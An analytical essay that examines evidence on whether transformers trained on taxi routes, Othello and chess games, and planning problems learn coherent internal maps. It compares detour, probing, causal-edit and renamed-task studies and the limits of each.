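No street was closed at any point, although MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, quotes Keyon Vafa as saying that accuracy falls to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". In the paper, 1% is the chance that any given move is replaced. The networks therefore had no closures to discover, and because their input included the forced moves, they had all the information they needed to work out where the taxi was.

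The table gives the fraction of rides that succeeded.

| Type of detour | Training routes | p = 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
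| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors are as large as 0.05, so small differences in the table, such as 0.69 against 0.66, mean little.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.69 suggests that a single forced move was usually enough to make a ride fail. The shortest-path routes in the training data averaged about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 68% of rides of that length will have no forced move (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68). The model completed 69%, so it seems to have finished nearly all the undisturbed rides and hardly any of the others. This is a rough estimate, because rides vary in length. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on the same shortest-path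 data and also got 0.69, this time from 1,000 trials.

The random-walk model, by contrast, completed 97% of rides when half of its moves were replaced at random. It completed about half when three quarters of its moves were replaced with the legal move it ranked lowest. Its compression score of 0.50 gave no reason to expect this, so the two tests don't measure the same thing.

### The same test on Othello

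In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own. Trapped discs change colour, so one unexpected move can alter which moves are legal elsewhere on the board.

Vafa and colleagues tested two Othello networks from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), a study showing that editing a network's internal record of the board changes the moves it predicts. One network was trained on championship games and the other on games of random legal moves. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, and the random-game model scored 0.98.

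The researchers then replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. This is a forced deviation rather than a detour test, because the networks only had to keep playing legally and had no goal to get back to. With 1% of moves replaced at random, 66% of the championship model's games stayed legal, but with 10% replaced, only 5% did. For the random-game model, at least 96% of games stayed legal, even when half of its moves were replaced by the legal moves it ranked lowest.

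The championship model scored perfectly without replacements, but on held-out championship games, Li and colleagues found that its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game model. The most likely explanation is that the championship model stays in familiar positions when it makes all the moves itself. If so, its perfect score is a poor measure of how well it learned the rules.

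### What the training data contributed

Shortest-path routes never include a wrong turn. After one, the shortest-path model's input is out of distribution (unlike anything, or almost anything, in the training data) for the rest of the ride. Random walks are full of pointless turns and loops, so the random-walk model's training data includes many examples of continuing from odd places. Vafa gives a similar explanation for Othello in the MIT article. Games between random players include every kind of legal move, "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make".

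The same detours were therefore closer to some models' training data than to others'. A ride with random forced turns closely resembles the random-walk model's training examples, which partly explains its high scores. The shortest-path model had to generalise much further.

The random-walk model was also about 17 times as large as the shortest-path model, and its training data contained 39 times as many symbols. The noisy shortest-path model had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and, counting repeated passes, processed more data in training, about 8.4 billion symbols against 4.7 billion. Yet it was no better at recovering from detours than the small shortest-path model. Model size and the amount of data processed therefore can't explain the gap between the taxi models, although the random-walk data did have more distinct routes. There is no such comparison for Othello.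 The random-game model learned from 20 million games and the championship model from roughly 112,000, so the number of games could account for much of the difference between them.

Later attempts to improve the taxi models also suggest that the choice of training routes matters more than the training method. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the shortest-path data to predict several moves ahead and to keep those predictions consistent with the network's later internal states. Their best version raised the success rate with 1% random detours from 0.69 to only 0.73.

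The random-walk data left more room for improvement. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance had not leveled off after one pass through the data, so they made six. With 75% random detours, ordinary next-move training then reached 85%, compared with 74% in the original study. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised this to 95%, as did training it to predict several moves ahead. A transformer can therefore learn more from these routes than the original score showed. Maps reconstructed from the improved networks still contained some false streets.

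### The inference to an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City" and that this was why the networks failed on detours. The first claim follows closely from their definition of recovery, which requires that a network be able to generate all the legal routes and no others. These networks clearly generated illegal routes.

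The second claim is an inference about causes, and the evidence for it is weaker. The taxi model with the best compression and distinction scores also handled detours best, and the same was true in Othello. We would expect this pattern if incoherent maps caused the failures. But it covers only five networks, and the variety of the training data could have improved the scores and the recovery from detours separately. All of the evidence also comes from the networks' outputs, and a network could give bad directions because its map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on a correct one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and dispute that its failures show an incoherent map.

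## Did the taxi model lack a map, or fail to use it?

A driver with an accurate street map can still get lost if she mistakes one corner for another, or if she knows where she is but chooses a road that leads away from her destination. Having a map, locating oneself on it and navigating by it are separate abilities, but a failure in any of them can look the same from outside. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the large random-walk network has a good map and that its illegal turns come mainly from trouble locating the taxi on it.

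### Reading and changing the taxi's position

The network processes the ride through 48 layers in sequence. At each layer, its activity for the latest move is a list of 1,600 numbers. Beckmann and colleagues averaged these lists over many visits to one intersection and subtracted the average for the whole city, which left a pattern characteristic of that intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity.

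At layer 18, this method picked the right intersection 99.7% of the time on 4,000 new rides. A high average can hide a few badly represented intersections, so the researchers also scored each one separately. The method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections that came up, and its lowest score was 77.8%.

Being able to read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity doesn't show that the network uses it, so the researchers also made causal edits, which are deliberate changes to that activity. Suppose the destination is one move east of intersection X and one move north of intersection T. After the taxi makes a single move and arrives at X, the researchers subtract X's pattern from the activity at layer 11 and add T's. If the network relies on this record of its position, it should now choose north, although the right move from X is east.

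In 200 scenes like this, the network chose the move that was right for T 93.0% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8.0% of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections instead. Across all 24,877 available scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test. This is strong evidence that the network uses its recorded position to choose moves. But each scene came one move after the start of a ride and one move before its end, where navigation is about as easy as it can be.

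### Where the streets lead

A map also needs connections between places. When the researchers fed an intersection's average activity straight into the network's output stage, the moves with a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones for 99.4% of intersections. But this result doesn't show whether the network also represents where each move leads, so they ran two more tests.

For the steering test, they inserted an intersection's pattern into a short artificial input, added a move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. For the probing test, they trained eight probes, one for each compass direction, to predict the next intersection from the network's activity on ordinary rides. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves at intersections left out of their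 training.

The evidence for streets is weaker than for intersections, partly because the two tests can give different results. In a smaller network that had also learned to predict its own next internal state, the correct intersection was in the top five in only 17.5% of steering trials, but the probes were right 94.8% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probes more, because another small network's steering scores fell during training while its other abilities improved. Their choice is reasonable, but a probe shows only that the next intersection can be predicted from the activity, not that the network itself makes the prediction.

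### The goal compass

To reach the destination, the network must also choose between legal moves. The researchers sorted rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination and compared the network's average activity in each group. They found a circular pattern, which they call the goal compass. Its angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees on new rides.

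Overwriting the compass made the taxi head in whatever direction the researchers chose, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees over up to 12 moves. Removing the compass cut the share of rides that reached the goal from 94% to 23% for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, but 99.5% of moves were still legal. A test that counts only legal moves would therefore barely detect that the network had lost most of its ability to navigate.

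### Superposition and interference

Reserving one number for each intersection would keep them completely separate, but a network with 1,600 numbers has too few for more than 4,500 intersections. It can still represent them all with overlapping patterns of numbers, which is called superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons, the units whose activity such numbers record. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of neurons, and ten neurons make 45.

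The drawback is interference. Suppose each word's score is the sum of its two neurons' activity. A signal of 10 for "chair" puts 10 on neurons 1 and 3, so "chair" scores 20 and the other words score 10 each. Stray activity of 6 on neuron 2 raises "cat" and "bread" to 16, and "chair" still wins. But if the signal for "chair" is only 4, "chair" scores 8 and the other two score 10, so the same stray activity produces the wrong word.

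In the taxi network, 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among the intersection patterns. The average angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. This limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections. If both allow only north and east, for example, its next move will still be legal.

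### How a weak signal leads to an illegal turn

The network keeps a running record of the taxi's position instead of recalculating it from the full list of moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position information from all earlier steps cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%. The network can often use these recent positions to correct a mistake before it does any harm.

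The researchers examined rides between random pairs of intersections, like those used to reconstruct the street maps. They used the strength of the true intersection's pattern as the position signal. When the network briefly confused two intersections but recovered, the median signal was 360, and the wrong intersection typically had all the same legal moves as the right one. In one group of fatal errors, the median was 244, and the two intersections shared only about a third of their legal moves. In the worst group, the median was 171, and they typically shared none.

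The table shows how often each kind of failure caused an illegal move, first on these rides and then on rides with adversarial detours.

| State of the network just before the illegal move | Random pairs, no detours | Adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|
| An intersection with a related pattern is most active | 25% | 33% |
| An intersection with an unrelated pattern is most active | 29% | 49% |
| The right intersection is most active, but others add support for an illegal move | 24% | 9% |
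| A signal to stop short of the destination appears, along with stray activity | 16% | 9% |

Most of the remaining 6% in the first column came from random sampling of the network's output, which picked an illegal move even though the network gave such moves almost no probability.

Causal edits support this explanation. Weakening the signal and adding stray activity made the network produce illegal moves on rides that had been going well. Clearing the stray activity just before a failure cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. On the detour rides, random edits of the same size cut it by at most 9%.

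### Why repeated forced deviations cause trouble

Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced move did little harm. In the adversarial test with a 75% chance of replacement, the position signal changed about as much after a forced move as after a move the network had chosen.

The effect of the forced moves builds up, because the legal move that the network ranks lowest nearly always leads away from the destination. After 60 moves, the taxi was typically about 30 moves away. It then came closer again, because the test allows only forced moves that leave enough time to arrive.

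Training included very few states that were late in a ride but still far from the destination. Half of the random walks started within nine moves of their destination. On similar rides kept out of training, only 0.4% of states were at least 40 moves into the ride with at least 20 still to go, compared with 32.3% on the detour rides. The position signal is weaker in these states, so stray activity is more likely to override it. Distance from the destination seems to matter in itself. When the researchers kept the route fixed and swapped a nearby destination for a distant one, the signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. They don't know what purpose this serves, if any.

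The same conditions help explain the network's compression score of about 0.5, which had seemed to show that it often failed to recognise when two routes led to the same state. In all 146 pairs of routes tested, its activity indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. The researchers then took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because a single rejected move fails a pair and longer continuations contain more moves that could be rejected. But if the network had failed to recognise that the routes ended at the same intersection, it should have scored poorly for nearby destinations too.

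### How much a stronger position signal helps

In 10,000 rides with adversarial detours, the network stopped at the destination in 63.6%, made an illegal move in 25.6% and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%. If the main problem is a weak position signal, strengthening it should help. The researchers added the true intersection's pattern at layer 11 after every move. In 1,000 rides with the original test code, this raised success from 63.1% to 71.9%.

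That gain is too large to be due to chance, but it removes only about a quarter of the failures. The same repair helped more on rides between random pairs without detours, raising the share with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. It may help less on detours because it strengthens the correct signal without clearing the stray activity, or because some of those rides fail for reasons unrelated to position. The experiment therefore shows that trouble locating the taxi causes some detour failures, but it leaves most of them unexplained.

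The repair also depends on outside help, because the researchers tracked the taxi on the real street map and gave the network its position after each move. The result shows that the network can use its map better when it is given its position, but not that it could have worked out its position by itself.

### The networks with poor maps

Beckmann and colleagues took the same measurements on the two shortest-path networks and on two smaller random-walk networks from Teoh and colleagues. The detours were again adversarial, with a 75% chance of replacement.

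| Training | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Intersections where the position edit usually works | Next intersection predicted by probes | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
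| Random walks, small network that also predicts its own next internal state | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The top two rows limit the rebuttal, because in the shortest-path networks failure on detours does go with a poor map, or at least one these methods can barely find. Both networks still have a working goal compass, with steering errors of about 26 and 23 degrees. They seem to have learned roughly which way to head without reliably tracking where they are. That may be enough for an undisturbed shortest route, but it isn't enough after a forced turn.

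The three random-walk networks show the opposite pattern: their maps are similar, but their success rates differ. On rides between random pairs, a wrong intersection was most active in 1.5% of steps in the large network, compared with 0.6% and 0.2% in the small ones. Teoh and colleagues made their networks narrow but kept all 48 layers, because extra depth helps a transformer keep track of position. They also trained their networks for six times as long, so the design may not be why they do better.

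A small network tested at several points in training shows the same gap between having a map and using it reliably. After 45,000 training steps, the researchers could already read 97.6% of its intersections at least 90% of the time, but it completed only 59.5% of detour rides. By 300,000 steps, the share of intersections they could read that reliably had risen two points to 99.6%, while detour success had risen to 77.0%.

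### The 91% probe score

The 12.7% for the shortest-path network seems inconsistent with the 91% that Vafa and colleagues got when they used a probe to read the same network's position. The figures differ partly because the 91% is an average over moments in rides, while the 12.7% is a share of intersections, each counted equally. Busy intersections can therefore keep the 91% high even if the probe often misreads quiet ones.

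The result also depends on how position is read from the network's activity. A trained probe can use any combination of numbers that separates the intersections, whereas the averaging method works only if the activity at each intersection stays close to its own average. In a separate comparison on the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3% with a trained probe, close to the original figure, and 53.9% with averages. The activity therefore contains a good deal of information about position. But the probe's patterns worked less well than the averaged ones for causal edits. They changed the next move as predicted only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averaged patterns and 2.5% with no edit.

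This makes it hard to say exactly what the shortest-path network lacks. As Beckmann and colleagues point out, their reading score depends both on whether a network has distinct patterns for its intersections and on whether it activates the right one. A low score could mean that the network has no map or that it fails to locate the taxi on it. The low street score doesn't show which, because similar probes identified even the taxi's current position only 50.3% of the time at intersections left out of training.

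### Comparing the detour scores

The large random-walk network completed 51% of rides with 75% adversarial detours in the original study and 63.1% in the new one. Vafa and colleagues counted rides that were valid from start to finish, while Beckmann and colleagues counted rides in which the network produced the end marker at the destination. These rules should be equivalent, because the end marker is legal only at the destination and an illegal move makes a ride fail under either rule. The original figure has a standard error of five points, so chance could explain part of the gap, and small differences in test settings may explain the rest.

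Scores from Teoh and colleagues are harder to compare. They used random detours and left out destinations more than 50 moves away, so that failures would be more likely to reflect a bad map than a limited ability to plan far ahead. Training a network to predict its own next internal state raised their score by ten points, but by only one point on the adversarial test.

Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. They could reply that a network that still produces illegal routes hasn't recovered a map by their definition, even if it has an accurate internal record of the streets. But they attributed the failed detours to an incoherent map, and given the new evidence, that is no longer the best explanation for the random-walk network.

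## What do unfamiliar board positions and altered rules show?

In a board game, an experimenter can set up an unusual position directly, without forcing any of the agent's moves. Chess suits such tests because its rules are fixed, a simple program can check whether a move is legal, and chess engines (specialised programs that play far better than any person) can estimate how good the move is.

An unfamiliar position under the ordinary rules leaves everything the agent knows about the pieces correct. Rearranging the pieces at the start also keeps the rules, but it makes memorised openings useless. New rules or a new aim make some of the agent's knowledge wrong, so the agent has to disregard it.

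### A chess network on boards it had never seen

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 528 million positions from online games. Each position was labeled with the top move from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The network's input is a FEN string, a line of text that lists the pieces row by row, whose turn it is, and a few details such as castling rights. It outputs a probability for every possible move, legal or illegal, without searching ahead.

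The researchers made sure that certain kinds of board were new to the network by removing about 2.5 million positions from its training data. These were positions that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as boards with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers also tested shuffled starting positions and an extreme set of boards that no normal game would produce.

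| Test boards | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Other familiar positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
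| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The share of legal moves fell by only a few points on most of the unfamiliar sets, while agreement with Stockfish often fell by more than half. This suggests that the network learned the rules in a more general form than it learned good play. But disagreeing with Stockfish is not always a mistake, because several moves may win equally easily on, for example, a board with three queens. On the puzzles, which each have one clearly best move, agreement hardly fell, even though the boards were odd in the same ways.

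The top-ten scores for starting positions are especially misleading. Only pawns and knights can move at the start, which allows at most 20 legal moves, and neither Stockfish nor the network ever moved a pawn just one square. Choosing at random among the remaining 12 moves would land in the top ten 83% of the time. The first-choice scores are more informative, because a random choice would match Stockfish's top move only 8% of the time.

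On the unfamiliar puzzles, the network made four illegal moves. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, which must stay in place because it shields the king from attack. Pinned pieces came up in 342 cases, so the network usually followed this rule.

### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces into the same order for both players. Horde gives White 36 pawns and no king. White still has to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of an engine and let it play on Lichess, a public chess site.

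| Game | Legal moves | Place in a tournament of six | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 |

In Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces, the network fell two places against the engines but kept its rating on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffle hurts both sides, while Stockfish searches every position afresh. If so, the steady Lichess rating shows only that the shuffle hurt the network no more than it hurt its opponents. An opponent that the shuffle doesn't affect gives a better measure of how much the network's play declined.

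Horde is a poor test of whether this network can adopt a new aim, because the network's input doesn't describe the aim. Mészáros and colleagues interpreted its better results as Black as a sign of some adaptation. The network won 31 of 250 games as White, and their table of results implies 45 of 250 as Black (their text gives 76, which is the total for both colours). But in the same table, Black also won 61% of the games that the engines played against each other, so the network's extra wins as Black are weak evidence of adaptation.

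### General-purpose models on random boards

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested general-purpose language models on 500 positions in each of three classes. The familiar positions were openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The partly familiar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the random boards, a program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

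Each model received the position as a FEN string, without a list of legal moves, and had to name the best move. The table shows how often the named move was illegal.

| Model | Reasoning | Familiar | Partly familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | None | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | Moderate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
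| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows use the simpler one, which names the starting and finishing squares, and the other rows use standard chess notation. In standard notation, all three GPT models made illegal moves on at least 70% of random boards with little or no reasoning. The rates therefore depend partly on the notation, but every model did worst on random boards in both.

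The figure for Claude needs more caution because many of its answers were cut off. Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and counted an answer as illegal if they couldn't extract a move from it. On 200 of the 500 random boards, Claude started reasoning in ordinary prose and reached the limit. The researchers defend counting these answers as failures because the prompt required a short answer in a fixed format. That is fair in a test of following instructions, but an unfinished answer is little evidence of whether the model knows the rules of chess. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's rate on random boards was 54.3%, but this estimate isn't reliable either, because the boards that prompted long answers may have been unusually hard.

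### What extra reasoning changes

Moving from minimal to moderate reasoning raised GPT-5's share of legal moves on random boards from 35.0% to 87.6%. On partly familiar boards, it eliminated illegal moves. The model averaged about 17,000 tokens per random board and about 3,400 per familiar one.

Pleiss and colleagues found that the relative improvement in move quality per token was smaller on unfamiliar boards, and concluded that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. The evidence doesn't really support such a strong conclusion. Reasoning prevented more illegal moves on random boards than on any others, even though memorised positions should help least there. The smaller gain per token may only mean that unfamiliar boards take more tokens to work through.

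Most of the remaining errors involve the rule that a player in check, whose king is under attack, must deal with the threat immediately. The side to move was in check on 54% of random boards, compared with 0.4% of familiar ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards with a check and 0.9% of those without one.

Part of the rise in illegal moves therefore comes from the rule that a player must respond to check, which the familiar boards hardly tested. A player who had never learned this rule would look almost perfect on the openings and do badly on random boards. But the rule doesn't explain the whole rise, because on boards without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% on partly familiar boards to 51.7% on random ones.

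### Why legality is the cleaner measure

The rules of chess are the same in every position, and deciding whether a move is legal requires no strategic judgement. Pleiss and colleagues argue that a player who knows the rules might need more time on a strange board but shouldn't break them more often. They had no human results on their positions to confirm this.

Move quality is harder to interpret because good moves may be harder to find on a strange board. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to measure quality by centipawn loss, the value a move gives away in hundredths of a pawn. Even Leela Chess Zero, a strong specialised engine, had average losses that ranged from 4 to 54 across the three classes. Their main average also counts every illegal move as a loss of 1,000, so it mixes legality with move quality. On legal moves alone, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 9 on familiar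 boards and 186 on random ones. On random boards, the GPT models with little or no reasoning did no better than a program choosing legal moves at random.

That program would get a perfect score for legality. The measure's main weakness is that an agent can keep making legal moves and still seldom reach its goal, as the taxi network did without its goal compass.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They don't know what the commercial models saw in training, so they estimated familiarity from a database of games. They also could not vary familiarity separately from other features of the board, such as the number of pieces. Random boards rarely have the pawn structures on which long-term strategy depends, so the results concern short-term calculation and rule-following more than strategic planning.

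### Why the two chess studies differ

Mészáros and colleagues found that at least 90% of a chess network's moves were legal on boards unlike any in its training, while much larger language models broke the rules on half or more of the random boards. The most obvious difference is that the chess network trained only on chess, using half a billion positions, while the general-purpose models learned the game from whatever chess their training happened to include.

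The reasoning budget also matters. The chess network doesn't reason step by step, so legal play doesn't require a long chain of reasoning after enough specialised practice. For a general-purpose model, reasoning can make up for much of the missing practice. GPT-5's 87.6% on random boards is close to the chess network's 90.2% on its most extreme set.

Both studies used FEN strings, but the models may process them differently. The chess network saw every training position in this format. Pleiss and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model may break the string for a strange board into unfamiliar fragments. They didn't test other formats, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared models' evaluations of the same chess positions from FEN strings and from descriptions in plain words, and found that the effect of format varied greatly from model to model. The two evaluations were consistent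 for 97.4% of positions with GPT-5.1 but only 54.2% with Grok 4.1 Fast.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, found similar variation in full games against an opponent that moved at random. Switching from a board drawn in chess symbols to a FEN string raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 73% to 95%, where 50% means equal wins and losses. It raised Grok 3 Mini's score only from 62% to 63%. Removing the option to look up legal moves lowered Grok's score to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%. Each score comes from only 30 games, so small differences mean little.

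The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. In *Game Arena* (2026), a series of contests between language models, a model that proposes an illegal move can try again several times before losing the game. A model needs less reliable knowledge to succeed under that rule than to make a legal move on the first attempt.

Finally, the boards differ in difficulty. In the most extreme set used by Mészáros and colleagues, Black has only a king and White is to move, so White can't be in check or have a pinned piece. The shuffled starting positions contain no checks either, but more than half of the random boards used by Pleiss and colleagues do. The fairest comparison would be to run the chess network on those random boards, which neither study did.

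### Swapping the knights and bishops

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked language models whether four-move chess openings were legal, first on a standard board and then on one where the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. The pieces still move as usual, but the new starting position changes which openings are legal. For example, White can normally begin by moving a knight to f3. After the swap, no knight can reach f3 on the first move, but one can reach e3.

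A model that works out each move from the starting squares should do about equally well on both boards, while one that recalls common openings should do worse after the swap. But a model could also fail because it overlooked the instruction about the new arrangement, so Wu and colleagues checked comprehension by asking where the knights and bishops start. A model that answers correctly but still misjudges the openings has understood the change but can't apply it reliably.

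The chess question was one of eleven tasks. Some of the others did change the rules, for example by having models add numbers in base 9, use a programming language that counts list items from one instead of zero, or play the card game SET with one rule reversed. The four models tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2, all did substantially worse on the altered tasks overall, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 mostly passed the comprehension checks, so misreading the instructions can't explain most of its errors.

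Models also did better with more common alternatives, such as bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than with bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some transferable reasoning with procedures tied to the usual version of a task. That is a reasonable description of those 2023 models, but their scores are now out of date, and some of the altered tasks may have been inherently harder.

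### Discovering new rules

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, hid the new rules from the models. They invented chess-like games in which some pieces followed special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Models saw a record of about ten to twelve moves and had to state the rule for each piece.

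Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one special rule in the chess task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's results on random boards, but that task required applying familiar rules. Here the models had to guess a rule from a few examples, and a wrong assumption early on could carry through all the reasoning that followed.

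The comparison between models was also uneven. For example, Jin and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although the full model has 671 billion. Their finding is a useful warning about discovering rules, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse at planning once they know the rules.

### The same planning problem under new names

In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, the agent moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. PlanBench, a 2023 collection of planning tests for language models, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and the facts about the blocks with unrelated words. The prompt gives all the rules in the new vocabulary. Only the names change, so any correct plan for one version can be translated into a correct plan for the other.

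The names used to disguise problems vary between tests. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), for example, distinguishes deceptive names from merely non-specific ones. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable, and the useful figure is how far a model's score drops when only the names change.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of them, respectively. With only 40 problems, the small rise at the end is probably noise, but the overall fall is clear. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length, so the planning itself did not become harder.

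Models that reason at length often lose much less accuracy. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 fell from 92% on ordinary Blocksworld to 18% on a renamed version, even when it wrote out its steps. QwQ-32B, which is much smaller than the leading models but trained to reason, did well on both. When it solved a renamed problem, it typically used 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning, far more than for an ordinary one.

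*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, and a later version added a model from 2026. The researchers created 360 new problems of eight kinds and replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Many of the problems were far harder than those in PlanBench. The largest new Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five.

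| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

A conventional planner ignores what names mean, so renaming doesn't affect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when names were changed, but in its reasoning it often recognised the disguised problems. It could identify Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules alone, so it might have used strategies remembered from training.

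Corrêa and colleagues therefore looked separately at the four kinds of problem that Gemini never identified. Gemini solved 141 of these with ordinary names and 134 with random ones, so recognising a familiar puzzle can't account for most of its success. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also found that Gemini 3 Pro still performed well on disguised problems. The early finding that new names make language models fail almost completely no longer holds for the strongest reasoning models. Their success shows that they can plan with rules given in the prompt.

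## How can failure to adapt be told apart from a harder task?

Renaming the blocks in Blocksworld leaves each puzzle exactly as hard as before, but most changes to a task also affect its difficulty. Suppose an agent solves 90% of mazes, but only 50% after an experimenter closes some passages. The agent may have been relying on remembered routes. But closing passages can also make the remaining routes longer and harder to find, so even an agent with a perfect map might do worse.

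The agent may also have relied on a spurious cue, a feature that correlated with success in training but doesn't determine which action is right. Someone who finds the station on weekdays by following people in office clothes will get lost on Sunday, even though the streets are the same and the walk is no harder.

### Controlling for difficulty

One way to tell failure to adapt from added difficulty is to change the task in a way that makes it easier. If the agent's score still falls, difficulty can't be the reason. This assumes that the new version is easier for the agent too, and a change that helps people may not help a neural network.

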